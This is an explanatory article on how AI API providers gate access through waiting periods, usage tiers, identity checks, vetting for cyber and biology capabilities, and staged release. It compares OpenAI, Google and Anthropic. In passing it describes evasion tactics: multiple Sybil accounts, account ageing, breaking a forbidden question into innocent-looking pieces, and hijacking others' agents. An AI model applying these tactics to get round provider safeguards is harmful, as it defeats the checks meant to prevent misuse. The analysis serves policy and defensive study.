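# Waiting periods, trust tiers and staged access as controls on misuse of AI APIs

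## What are onboarding delays and staged access, and whom are they meant to stop?

Companies that sell access to large AI models over the internet rarely give a new customer everything on the first day. A new account usually has a low monthly spending limit, which may rise only after some days. Some features may stay locked until the owner submits a passport, and the most capable models may be available only to organisations the company has picked. "Onboarding delay" is a loose name for measures that delay a new account's full access, and "staged access" means opening a model or feature to some users before others. Companies adopt these measures partly to stop people from using models to do harm, and partly for ordinary business reasons such as keeping their servers from overloading.

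How much harm onboarding delays and staged access prevent depends on the measure and the misuser. A three-day wait may be enough to make a bored teenager lose interest, but it will hardly affect an intelligence service that plans months ahead.

### Accounts, keys and limits

An application programming interface, or API, lets one piece of software send requests to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models this way. A customer opens an account, often in an organisation's name, adds a payment method and creates a key, a long secret string that the customer's software sends with every request. The key links each request to an account and a bill, but anyone who has it can use it, so the provider can't tell from the key alone who wrote a request.

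A rate limit caps how much a customer may send in a short time. Providers count both requests and tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word) per minute, and whichever limit the customer reaches first applies. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Rate limits*, a customer limited to 20 requests a minute uses up that limit with 20 tiny requests, even if almost all of the token allowance remains. Further requests then return an error until the allowance refills. Anthropic's *Rate limits* distinguishes rate limits from spend limits, which cap how much an organisation may spend in a calendar month.

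A limit's effect depends on what the provider attaches it to. Google applies rate limits to a project and OpenAI applies them to organisations and projects, so a customer who creates ten keys inside one project gains no extra capacity. Opening ten separate accounts can add capacity, unless the provider can link them. In what security researchers call a Sybil attack, one actor runs many accounts that appear to belong to different people.

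### Five measures that often go under one name

Developers tend to group these measures together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes a passage from the chipmaker Nvidia that puts identity screening for heavy users, caps on requests and time-based quotas in a single sentence, though they place quite different demands on a user. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern deployed AI models, lists account identity, access control and rate limiting as separate mechanisms, all already in commercial operation. It helps to divide these measures a little further when considering misuse.

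| Measure | What the user gives up | What the provider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Time | Some days or weeks before an account can do much |
| Usage tier | Money, or the effort of building a record of use | A ceiling on load, losses and output per account |
| Identity verification | Anonymity | A name behind the account, and an obstacle to signing up again |
| Review of an application | Evidence about purpose and background, usually with anonymity too | Grounds for judging whether the intended use is legitimate |
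| Staged release | For those outside the first group, the model itself until later | Experience with a small group before wider exposure |

A strict waiting period is a fixed time that must pass regardless of what the account's owner does. Waiting periods are rarely used alone. Google combines one with a payment threshold. Customers reach its upper tiers only 3 or 30 days after their first successful payment, and spending more does not shorten the wait.

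A usage tier sets how fast an account may call the API and how much it may spend each month. OpenAI moves an organisation up once its total credit purchases reach a threshold, with no stated number of days. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing. It may start new organisations on an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits until they have a history, which works like a delay with no published length. OpenAI also warns developers that reaching a spending threshold does not give them access to every model.

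Identity verification removes the customer's anonymity. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for an original government-issued document and a selfie, or for business records, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. In April 2025 IT Brew (2025), a trade publication, reported that one document could verify a new organisation every 90 days, so a banned developer with a single passport had to wait up to 90 days to verify again. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the 2025 check a "baby step". Under the present rule, the same developer needs someone else's passport.

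Proof of identity doesn't show what someone intends to do, so providers review applications to try to learn this. They do so mostly for restricted capabilities, meaning models or kinds of answer that they withhold from ordinary accounts because of the harm these could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work at Google DeepMind or a similar laboratory. The developer would first decide which uses deserve access. Applicants would then submit a statement of intended use, much as university researchers submit protocols for dual-use work (work with both legitimate and harmful uses), and the developer would check over time whether their queries match it. OpenAI already runs a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI describes it as based on identity and trust, and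 even approved users may not create malware, steal data or test systems without authorisation.

The broader term "know your customer" (KYC) comes from banking. It covers identifying customers, judging how risky they are and watching what they do afterwards, so it includes both verification and review.

Staged release differs from the other controls because it restricts a model rather than an account. When a developer holds a model back, a new customer cannot reach it by waiting out a timer or buying more credit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported an example of each approach from April 2026. Anthropic had judged a model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for wide release, while OpenAI was adding verification levels so that more defenders could get powerful tools. Shah and colleagues describe another version of staged release, in which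 the developer first releases a weaker system, perhaps without the ability to use software tools, and uses the delay to look for misuse and test safeguards rather than to deter impatient users.

### Why a low limit is not proof of a misuse policy

OpenAI says its rate limits are meant to prevent abuse, give every customer fair access, and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it, which is an attack on the service rather than a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic says its limits are meant to curb misuse, manage capacity, and reduce accidental overspending. It describes the low starting limits for new organisations as part of its defence against fraud and abuse.

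Many of the other restrictions protect providers from financial loss. OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing?* describes "trust tiers" that depend on usage and payment history. New accounts pay in advance, and OpenAI removes the corresponding credit when someone disputes a payment. It cannot remove credit that a thief has bought with a stolen card and already spent, so a low usage limit keeps the loss small. The "trust" seems to be largely trust that the customer will pay. Two Google product managers, Stephen and Babar (2026), explained in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that their company's tiers help manage aggregate load and keep access equitable, with upgrades as a customer's "payment history matures". They did not mention dangerous uses, although Google's technical documentation lists protection against abuse among the purposes of rate limits.

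Tiers can still reduce misuse, since a limit introduced to prevent unpaid bills also restrains spammers. But it is hard to infer from a tier alone what the provider was trying to prevent. The purpose of identity checks is clearer. When OpenAI introduced its own in 2025, it said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

### Four kinds of misuser

In their published safety policies, developers are vague about whom they expect to face. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares twelve developers' policies on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining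 the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing actors, including money and time horizon. Those two matter most for waiting periods, because it is hard to choose the length of a wait without some idea of how much time an attacker is prepared to spend.

**The impulsive or casual user** wants free computing or a forbidden answer out of curiosity or anger, and needs only a handful of requests. Zhang's shortest time horizon, under 24 hours, fits this person. Such users may be numerous, but they seem to be rare among people who commit serious violence. Zhang cites an American study of terrorism between 1980 and 2016. Of the 272 cases with usable dates, about 5% involved less than a day of planning, a fifth took ten days or less, and roughly three quarters took more than 20 days. Those cases mostly predate modern AI and are only a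 rough proxy for its misuse, and AI help may shorten planning. Still, they suggest that a wait of a few days would stop few would-be attackers, particularly because an attacker can open the account early and make other preparations during the wait.

**The persistent novice working alone** is hard to stop with any limit on volume. This person may want one dangerous answer, such as the missing step in making a pathogen or a poison, and one request can be enough to get it. If the model refuses, the novice can try different wordings or break the question into innocent-looking pieces, a technique that Shah and colleagues discuss. Even a very tight limit of 20 requests a minute allows 1,200 attempts an hour. A spend cap does little more, since ordinary consumer access to frontier models falls in the cheapest of Zhang's five budget classes, under $1,000. Limits on volume matter more when the novice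 wants the model to carry out an attack rather than explain it, because even a beginner then needs volume. Zhang points to work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they can use more tokens.

**The organised fraud or resale business** needs volume above all. It may want stolen computing to resell, or bulk output such as scam messages and fake profiles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes criminal groups that run as service providers, which can spread the cost of getting accounts over many customers. One of Zhang's sample profiles is a criminal gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million to spend but a time horizon of no more than a week. In theory, a 30-day wait should deter such a gang far more than a fee. But it could also prepare accounts in advance and leave them quiet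 until they pass for established ones, which is known as account ageing.

**The state-backed or corporate team** wants to run sustained operations. For a state, these can include espionage, propaganda or malware development. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that attackers have mostly used language models to speed up work they already did, and only rarely for new kinds of attack. A company may instead want to distill a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. Distillation takes a great many answers, so volume limits hinder it, and Shah and colleagues name rate limits as one possible response to copying through an API. These teams are seldom short of time. According to figures Zhang takes from the security firm Mandiant, about one in eight intrusions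 in 2025 went undetected for more than six months. Ansari's survey rates the available controls as ready only against users of low to medium capability. This rating is expert judgment, not a measured result, but it fits the resources these teams have.

The four groups overlap. A novice can buy access from a resale business. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, let less skilled people attempt attacks that once required a team. It also points out that criminals can hijack other people's agents. A criminal who does so avoids the waiting period and identity check, because the legitimate owner has already completed them.

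### Four ways a measure could help

The simplest purpose of onboarding delays and staged access is to deter some people before they attempt misuse. A wait could deter someone whose motive fades quickly, and an identity check could deter someone who fears the police. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling access to AI computing, draws on banks' experience to argue that verified identities and auditable records discourage misuse by making use traceable. This depends on the misuser having something to lose if the misuse is traced to the name on the identity document.

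These measures can also give the provider time to detect a problem account before raising its limits. A cardholder may report a stolen card, or an investigator may connect the new account to a banned one. But if the owner leaves the account idle, the provider has no prompts to examine and may learn little during the wait.

Some misuse will get past detection for a while, and a cap on speed or spending can limit the damage. This works when harm grows with volume, as with spam, resold computing and distillation, but works badly when a single answer causes most of the harm. It also depends on how many accounts the actor has, because a cap of $500 a month per account still allows $50,000 a month across a hundred accounts.

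Finally, a measure can link conduct to a person, so that the provider can ban the individual as well as the account and give investigators a name. A waiting period alone does not do this, and a payment record helps only if the card is genuine. Identity verification is designed for this purpose, but it fails when the verified person has sold or lent the account to someone else.

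## What must a new API account do to get higher limits?

OpenAI now requires only payment to raise a new account's limits. Until October 2026, it also required a wait of between a week and a month after the first payment to reach the higher tiers. Google still requires both payment and a wait, though it has cut the shorter of its two waits from 30 days to three. Anthropic has stopped selling its higher tiers and now assigns them automatically. All these rules limit how much an account can use the API, not whether it can access restricted capabilities.

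### How the rules changed

OpenAI used to have five paid tiers, and a user of its developer forum copied the full table into *How to move up in Usage Tiers*. The first tier cost $5 and had no wait. The other four each had a price and a waiting period that ran from the first successful payment, so a customer who paid $1,000 on the first day still had to wait 30 days for the top tier.

In practice the wait could last longer. In March 2026 a customer who had spent about $70 in two months asked, in *API account active for two months but still Tier 1*, why the account had not moved up. The published rule at the time required $50 in payments and a seven-day wait. Another user explained that OpenAI rechecked an account only when its owner bought more credit, so someone who paid everything in the first week could stay at Tier 1 indefinitely. A participant who appears to work for OpenAI accepted the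 correction and wrote that the company was improving the process. The actual test was therefore slightly stricter than the published one, because a second payment had to go through at least a week after the first.

As far as outsiders can tell, the waits ended on 6 October 2026. According to that day's entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company cut its five tiers to three, called Build, Launch and Grow, which depend only on total purchases. *OpenAI Usage Tiers Drop to Three, and the Decisions API Opens* (Digital Matters, 2026), a guide for web agencies, cites OpenAI's forum announcement to report that existing customers moved to the new tiers automatically and that the total purchases required for the top tier fell from $1,000 to $500.

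"Simplified" explains little, but it fits the circumstances. 机器之心's *OpenAI四连更！API最高档付费砍半，Auto-review全面免费* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the change as one of 28 daily improvements that an OpenAI employee had promised users. On the same day, OpenAI made an automatic permission checker free and added meeting notes to one of its products. These changes look like an effort to remove annoyances, and nothing about them suggests that OpenAI had reassessed the risk of misuse.

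Google has moved in the same direction, but less far. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was a current model, Efstathiou complained in *Gemini Billing Tier 2 request* about the slow route to the second tier. A reply confirmed that customers had to spend $250, not counting free credits, and wait 30 days. By April 2026, another customer, hero1 (2026), cited a requirement of $100 and three days in *Unable to upgrade from Tier 1 to Tier 2*. The third tier still requires a 30-day wait and $1,000 in payments.

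Google counts spending on any of its cloud services towards these sums. A company that has rented Google's servers for years may therefore qualify for the third tier as soon as it starts using Gemini, and a criminal who takes over its account might qualify too.

Anthropic used to set prices for its higher tiers. In September 2025 the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) put the top tier at $400. *The Time Tax on API Access*, podcast notes from My Weird Prompts, lists credit purchases of $5, $40 and $200 for the lower tiers. The notes are weak evidence for the exact figures, though they also put the top tier at $400.

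Those prices no longer apply. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* states, "There's no deposit or purchase that moves you up." Customers can ask for higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones. A subscription can still help indirectly. If an organisation is linked to a Team plan for monthly API credit, Anthropic moves it to at least the "Build" tier (unrelated to OpenAI's), because the $500 of credit might otherwise exceed its spending limit.

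Anthropic does not publish the limits of the Evaluation tier, where some new customers begin. Anthropic says the tier is meant to prevent fraud and abuse, a clearer purpose than the other two companies give for their tiers, but its terms are harder for customers to find.

| Provider | Period | Payment needed for higher tiers | Published wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before 6 October 2026 | $50, $100, $250 and $1,000 | 7, 7, 14 and 30 days from first payment |
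| OpenAI | Since 6 October 2026 | $100 and $500 in total purchases, after $5 for the first paid tier | None |
| Google | About 2025 | $250 for the second tier | 30 days |
| Google | 2026 | $100 for the second tier, $1,000 for the third | 3 and 30 days from first payment |
| Anthropic | About September 2025 | $40, $200 and $400, after $5 for the first tier | None listed |
| Anthropic | Late 2026 | No purchase counts directly | None, but some new accounts start on the Evaluation tier |

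### What a $5 account can do

A new OpenAI account enters the Build tier when its owner buys $5 of credit, the smallest amount on sale. It can then send up to 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute on the larger current models, Astra, Sol and Terra. On Luna, a small and cheap model, the token limit is two million a minute.

A year ago, the same $5 bought much lower limits. Apidog's *GPT API rate limits*, a software vendor's guide, puts the old first tier at 500 requests a minute. According to a forum post titled *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, OpenAI raised the token limit for GPT-5, then its main model, from 30,000 to 500,000 a minute. Willison wrote about that increase in September 2025.

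| | Old first tier, GPT-5, late 2025 | Build tier, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 500 | 5,000 |
| Tokens per minute | 500,000 | 1 million (2 million on Luna) |
| Usage limit per month | $100 | $500 |
| Earliest move to the next tier | 7 days after first payment, with $50 paid | When purchases total $100 |

An account would spend the $5 long before it reached the monthly limit. At the prices OpenAI listed in September 2026, a request with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 0.7 cents on GPT-6 Sol, so $5 pays for about 700 such requests. An account running at its token limit would send them in about a minute. On GPT-6 Luna, $5 pays for about 14,000 requests, which would take roughly ten minutes.

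The Build tier's $500 monthly limit rarely affects customers who pay in advance. To spend more than $500, they must first buy more than $500 of credit, and by then the account qualifies for the Grow tier, which has a $200,000 monthly limit. The Build limit can still affect someone spending free credit. Since late October, eligible ChatGPT subscribers have been able to claim up to $500 of free credit a month.

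A $500 payment can move a new account to the highest published tier, possibly on the day it opens. The remaining check is in OpenAI's prepaid billing, where "trust tiers" limit how much credit an account may hold at once, so a large buyer may have to use some credit before buying more.

Under OpenAI's old rules, a new account could spend no more than $100 in a month, and no payment could raise that limit until seven days had passed. Someone who wanted $5,000 worth of output in the first week needed fifty accounts, unless OpenAI made a special arrangement. Now one account could be enough, if the payments go through. The change therefore matters most for resellers, spammers and companies that distill other firms' models, and hardly at all for a novice who wants a single dangerous answer.

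### Limits that slow an account without a fixed wait

An account with high limits cannot always use them immediately, because OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer who has reached a million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. If traffic rises faster, OpenAI may reject requests with an error, even when the customer is well within the request and token limits. In September 2026 OpenAI gave this error its own code so that developers could distinguish it from errors caused by an overloaded server.

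The delay is a few hours. A customer who starts at one million tokens a minute and grows by 50% at each 15-minute step reaches 1.5ⁿ million after *n* steps. The Grow limit for the larger models is 40 million tokens a minute, which the customer passes at the tenth step, after two and a half hours. Luna's limit of 180 million takes thirteen steps, or three and a quarter hours.

This could slow down a thief who has just stolen a key and wants to use it heavily before the owner notices, but it would barely inconvenience anyone who can plan a day ahead. The rule also applies regardless of an account's age, so a long-standing customer with a sudden rush of traffic can get the same error. OpenAI suggests that large customers who often get this error consider paying for reserved capacity. That advice makes more sense if the rule exists mainly to protect the servers.

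Google limits how fast an account can spend. It rejects further requests once spending over the previous ten minutes reaches $10 in the first paid tier, or $200 in the second and third. The allowance returns gradually as earlier spending drops out of the ten-minute window.

A first-tier account can spend $10 every ten minutes, or $60 an hour, so it needs a little over four hours to reach its $250 billing cap. A second-tier account can reach its $2,000 cap in 100 minutes. Google's stated aim is to protect customers from unexpected charges, and a few hours may be enough for a warning to reach the owner of a stolen key. Because the limit is set in dollars, it restricts someone running long, expensive jobs more than someone sending short questions to a cheap model.

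Google applies the ten-minute limits only to some accounts, depending on their "billing history and account standing", so two customers in the same tier may be under different rules without either knowing why.

### A gateway that still counts days

Some smaller companies still base their rules mainly on account age. One is LLM Gateway, which sells access to many developers' models through a single account. The company explains in *Trust Tiers* that "card testers and abuse rings hammer new accounts", while legitimate teams grow steadily. Card testers make small purchases to find out which stolen cards still work.

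A new organisation there may spend $25 a day and $250 a month. These limits rise to $100 and $1,000 after seven days, $500 and $5,000 after 30 days, $5,000 and $50,000 after 60 days, and $15,000 and $200,000 after 90 days. Customers can move up faster by spending, but never on the first day. The quickest route to the top tier takes $5,000 of use and 14 days. OpenAI's Grow tier has the same $200,000 monthly limit, but requires a tenth of the money and no wait.

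LLM Gateway also limits the credit an organisation can buy in any 24 hours, with the limit starting at $100, and ignores refunded payments when setting a customer's tier. Both rules make it harder to reach a higher tier with stolen cards. Under the second, a payment stops counting if the real cardholder later reverses it.

The slower route requires only that an account be old enough, so a criminal can open fifty accounts, leave them untouched for 90 days and then use them all at the highest standard limits. This is the simplest form of account ageing. The faster route at least produces some activity for the company to examine. LLM Gateway presumably accepts this weakness in the slower route because the people it most wants to keep out are in a hurry, since a stolen card may stop working within days.

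### Why did the waits shrink?

The answer depends partly on what the waits were for, and two users of OpenAI's forum, neither speaking for the company, disagreed about that. One, quoted in *Usage Tier Not Upgrading From Free Tier*, described the first week as a period for detecting early fraud. The other, in *What is tier system in one ai*, thought the waits were due to a shortage of computing power.

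If the shortage was the reason for the waits, OpenAI might have dropped them because it had more capacity. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July 2026 and made GPT-5.6 Sol cheaper three weeks later. This gives the explanation some support, since price cuts would be easier if the models had become cheaper to run. But a week before the tiers changed, *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) still described computing power as the company's constraint. The 2025 increase for GPT-5 is stronger evidence against the explanation, because OpenAI raised the first tier's token limit more than sixteenfold but kept the seven-day wait. More capacity can explain the higher limits, but OpenAI could have raised them without dropping the waits.

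Prepayment also can't explain why OpenAI removed the waits in October, because its customers were already buying credit in advance in March 2026, when the seven-day rule still applied. Prepayment may have made it safer to remove the waits, since a company that takes the money first has less risk of unpaid bills.

Competition fits the timing better. Developers compare these limits, as Willison did in September 2025 when he noted that OpenAI's increase had put it ahead of Anthropic, whose top tier allowed two million input tokens a minute, but still well behind Google, which allowed eight million on its main models. Google had cut its 30-day wait to three days by April 2026, and OpenAI removed its waits six months later, the same autumn it began giving subscribers free API credit. This doesn't prove that one company was responding to another, but a developer with a product to launch can go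 to a competitor instead of waiting a month, so each company has a reason not to be the slowest. OpenAI also had a simpler motive, since its upgrade process had not been working as customers expected.

The remaining possible explanation is better fraud detection. A company that can tell a thief from a customer on the first day has little need to make both wait. Anthropic's rules come closest to this, since it can keep a doubtful newcomer on the Evaluation tier while others start with standard limits. Google has kept its published thresholds but can, in rare cases, refuse an upgrade because of "other factors" found in its review. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because its usage tiers now depend only on purchases and an account's history affects only the prepaid trust tiers.

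Companies have thus shortened or dropped their published waits for higher limits, and now rely partly on private judgments about risk instead. At OpenAI, a criminal group that can wait a week no longer faces a 30-day wait for the highest limits. Published rules are easy to plan around, because anyone preparing accounts in bulk knows how long to leave them and how much to spend. Hidden rules are harder to game, but a patient actor can still build up a harmless-looking history, and outsiders can't check how often the company trusts the wrong people or restricts legitimate customers.

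Most of the firm restrictions that remain apply to particular models. In late October, three weeks after it dropped the waits, OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to organisations it had approved, and customers cannot get access by buying more credit.

No one outside the companies knows whether misuse has risen since the waiting periods ended. OpenAI is in a good position to find out because it changed its rule on a single day, 6 October. It could compare the months before and after that date by how many new accounts it banned, how soon after opening those accounts broke its rules, and how much it lost to disputed payments. Its published rules contain no such figures, and neither do Google's or LLM Gateway's.

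## How do providers decide who may use restricted cyber and biology capabilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to apply for access to their most permissive security and biology models. Each company asks who the applicant is, who employs them and what they plan to do. How long applicants wait depends on how long a reviewer takes to decide.

### Why the right answer depends on who is asking

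A vaccine researcher needs to know which parts of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, and so does someone who wants to alter the virus to evade the immune system. If both ask a model the same question, a safety system that checks only the text has to treat them alike. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this example to argue that better filtering cannot solve the problem, because the information needed to tell the two users apart lies outside the conversation.

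A model that cannot verify who is asking will sometimes refuse researchers and sometimes help attackers. Attackers can make the second mistake more likely by breaking a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces. The model could ask what the information is for, but anyone can claim to work in a hospital. A credential that an outside body has issued and the provider can check is harder to fake.

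Wybitul proposes that models refuse grey-area requests unless the user has shown a suitable credential. The provider would first work with experts to sort sensitive material into categories by subject and risk, then choose a credential for each category. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

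A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would inspect each answer as the model wrote it. If the answer belonged to a restricted category and the user had no credential for that category, the system would refuse and identify the missing credential. If the classifier was unsure, the system could log the exchange and check the answer again before releasing it.

An identity check costs about $2 and mainly gives investigators a record to follow, though that may deter some people. A biosafety certificate is much stronger evidence because someone has already judged the holder fit to handle dangerous material. It is also much harder to get, and some countries have no equivalent, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who live there.

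Wybitul estimated how many queries such checks would affect by considering a deliberately crude system that required verification for everything related to pathogens. A search for strings such as "virus", "genom" and "infect" in the topic labels on a million anonymised Claude conversations matched 0.85% of them. For comparison, one existing set of safety filters wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

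The 0.85% is an average over users of Claude's free and Pro chat plans, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses. A virologist would trigger the check constantly. The search also matched labels containing "neuro", so the figure is probably too high for pathogens, but the data excluded API customers, among whom laboratories may be more common. Still, the figure suggests that even a badly targeted biology check would not affect most people.

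Wybitul's paper proposes a design but does not test it experimentally. The case for requiring credentials is strongest for requests that models already refuse, because legitimate users lose no access they had before. The added risk is that some people will obtain credentials they should not have. Requiring credentials for material that anyone can get today is harder to justify, because every legitimate user would then have to provide them.

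Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use vetting to give approved applicants looser restrictions than everyone else. They have also simplified vetting by approving an applicant for a whole level of security or biology work, instead of requiring a separate credential for each topic.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The dual-use argument also applies to computer security, where the skills used to find and repair a flaw can be used to exploit it too. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's ordinary models block most security work, though they still handle everyday jobs such as reviewing code and fixing known bugs.

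Until October 2026 the programme had one level of access. It now has three, all of which include Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Mythos, the version of its strongest model that it reserves for vetted users. Some organisations that maintain critical software already had Mythos through a separate scheme, Project Glasswing. The middle level's name refers to a "red team", a group that attacks systems with their owner's permission to find weaknesses.

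| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
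| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

*Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants, describes what they must provide. An individual shows a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work and how they will use Claude. For Defense Access, an organisation needs to add little more than a statement that it has certain account protections.

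Red Team Access requires evidence of an established security operation. An in-house team can use its employer's current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, or a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show that its testers are competent through professional certifications, published work or a redacted report. A specialist testing firm may need only one piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue.

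Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But it relies on the applicant's word for some important points, such as whether the organisation runs background checks on staff and whether its testers use devices it controls. An applicant could lie about both, and even an honest organisation could employ someone who misuses the access.

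Some of these requirements concern the age of the business, but none concerns the age of the API account. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. Registration alone would prove little, since a company can sit idle for a year, just as an API account can. But a firm with certified staff and a client has dealt with several other parties, and an impostor would have to deceive them or forge their records.

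For Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it is authorised to test systems such as flight controls or interbank transfers, and list the work it cannot do at the Red Team level. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify a company. Anthropic expects Defense Access to meet the needs of most operators of critical infrastructure.

An organisation that applies for one of the upper levels but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. A testing firm whose review takes a month could therefore start analysing malware within days. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, the closest the programme comes to a fixed waiting period. The week gives them time to find better evidence, and presumably stops them from rapidly resubmitting reworded versions of the same application.

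### What approved users must accept

*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French technology publication *LeMagIT*, describes the programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for Claude models without their filters. Anthropic requires users to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days. Organisations that already had an exemption from retention can keep it for internal work.

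Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every access level, so "without their filters" overstates what approval allows. The model may also refuse work that a user's level allows, because the filters are imperfect.

Many of the other rules protect against someone borrowing or stealing an approved user's access. An organisation with Defense Access may currently use only API keys that expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. From 15 December 2026 it must use much shorter-lived credentials. The instructions for the upper levels conflict. An organisation attests in its application that it replaces its keys at least every seven days, but the set-up steps for Anthropic's API console include turning keys off completely.

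The caps on users cover administrators too. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes enough people. Anthropic also requires security firms to get separate approval before using Claude on clients' systems. The firm's staff can then give the client a finished report, but the client can't send prompts to the model or see its raw answers. This rules out the most obvious kind of resale, in which an approved firm passes other people's questions to the model.

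### OpenAI's identity checks and Daybreak

OpenAI verifies identity separately from granting permission for sensitive work, so passing verification does not give access to every restricted model. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and can no longer verify another after waiting 90 days. For businesses, OpenAI may check official registration or tax records. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification.

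OpenAI grants permission for security work through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak. The programme has two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, individuals, businesses and governments can apply for Blue, while Red is available only to organisations, except for a few individuals who already have it.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme, pay for an eligible subscription and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in and holds a secret that can't be copied to another machine, so a stolen password alone is of little use. Someone who unregisters the key can lose access and have to verify their identity again. At least once, OpenAI has found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrawn Blue from the affected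 individuals and invited them to reapply.

OpenAI may ask organisations about their security expertise, the defensive work they plan and the account they intend to use. Reviewers then weigh identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion seems likely to favour well-known companies. OpenAI publishes no checklist as detailed as Anthropic's and no target for how quickly it will decide. Anthropic's more detailed list makes it easier for both honest applicants and impostors to prepare.

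Blue unlocks less on OpenAI's newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests for it only from approved network addresses.

Approval does not change a model's behaviour until someone switches Daybreak on for the request. This helps large companies keep the ordinary safeguards for employees doing ordinary work. Daybreak does not change a customer's data retention settings, whereas Anthropic requires retention to join unless the customer has an exemption. Customers may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work and may not resell it.

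### The same task at different levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what approval allowed in May, when the programme had different levels. In the first example, a user asked for a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A security team might want one to check that its fix works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

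The next request was to run that exploit against a live website and make the server report its operating system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused and suggested ways to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stricter verification, carried out the attack on a test service and returned the information.

OpenAI chose these demonstrations, so they reveal little about how consistently the models behave. They do show why OpenAI vets customers, since nothing in the second request proves that the user has permission to attack the site. GPT-5.5-Cyber can be more willing to help partly because OpenAI has vetted the customer and can monitor what the customer does.

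The levels at the two companies now match fairly closely, although their exact boundaries differ.

| Kind of work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code and fixing known flaws | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Malware analysis and incident response | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Authorised attacks to test security | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access |
| Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | No separate level | Specialized Access |

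Approved users mainly get a model that refuses fewer requests, not necessarily a more capable one. OpenAI said it had trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Anthropic goes further and sells the same model under two names. Fable is the public version, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.

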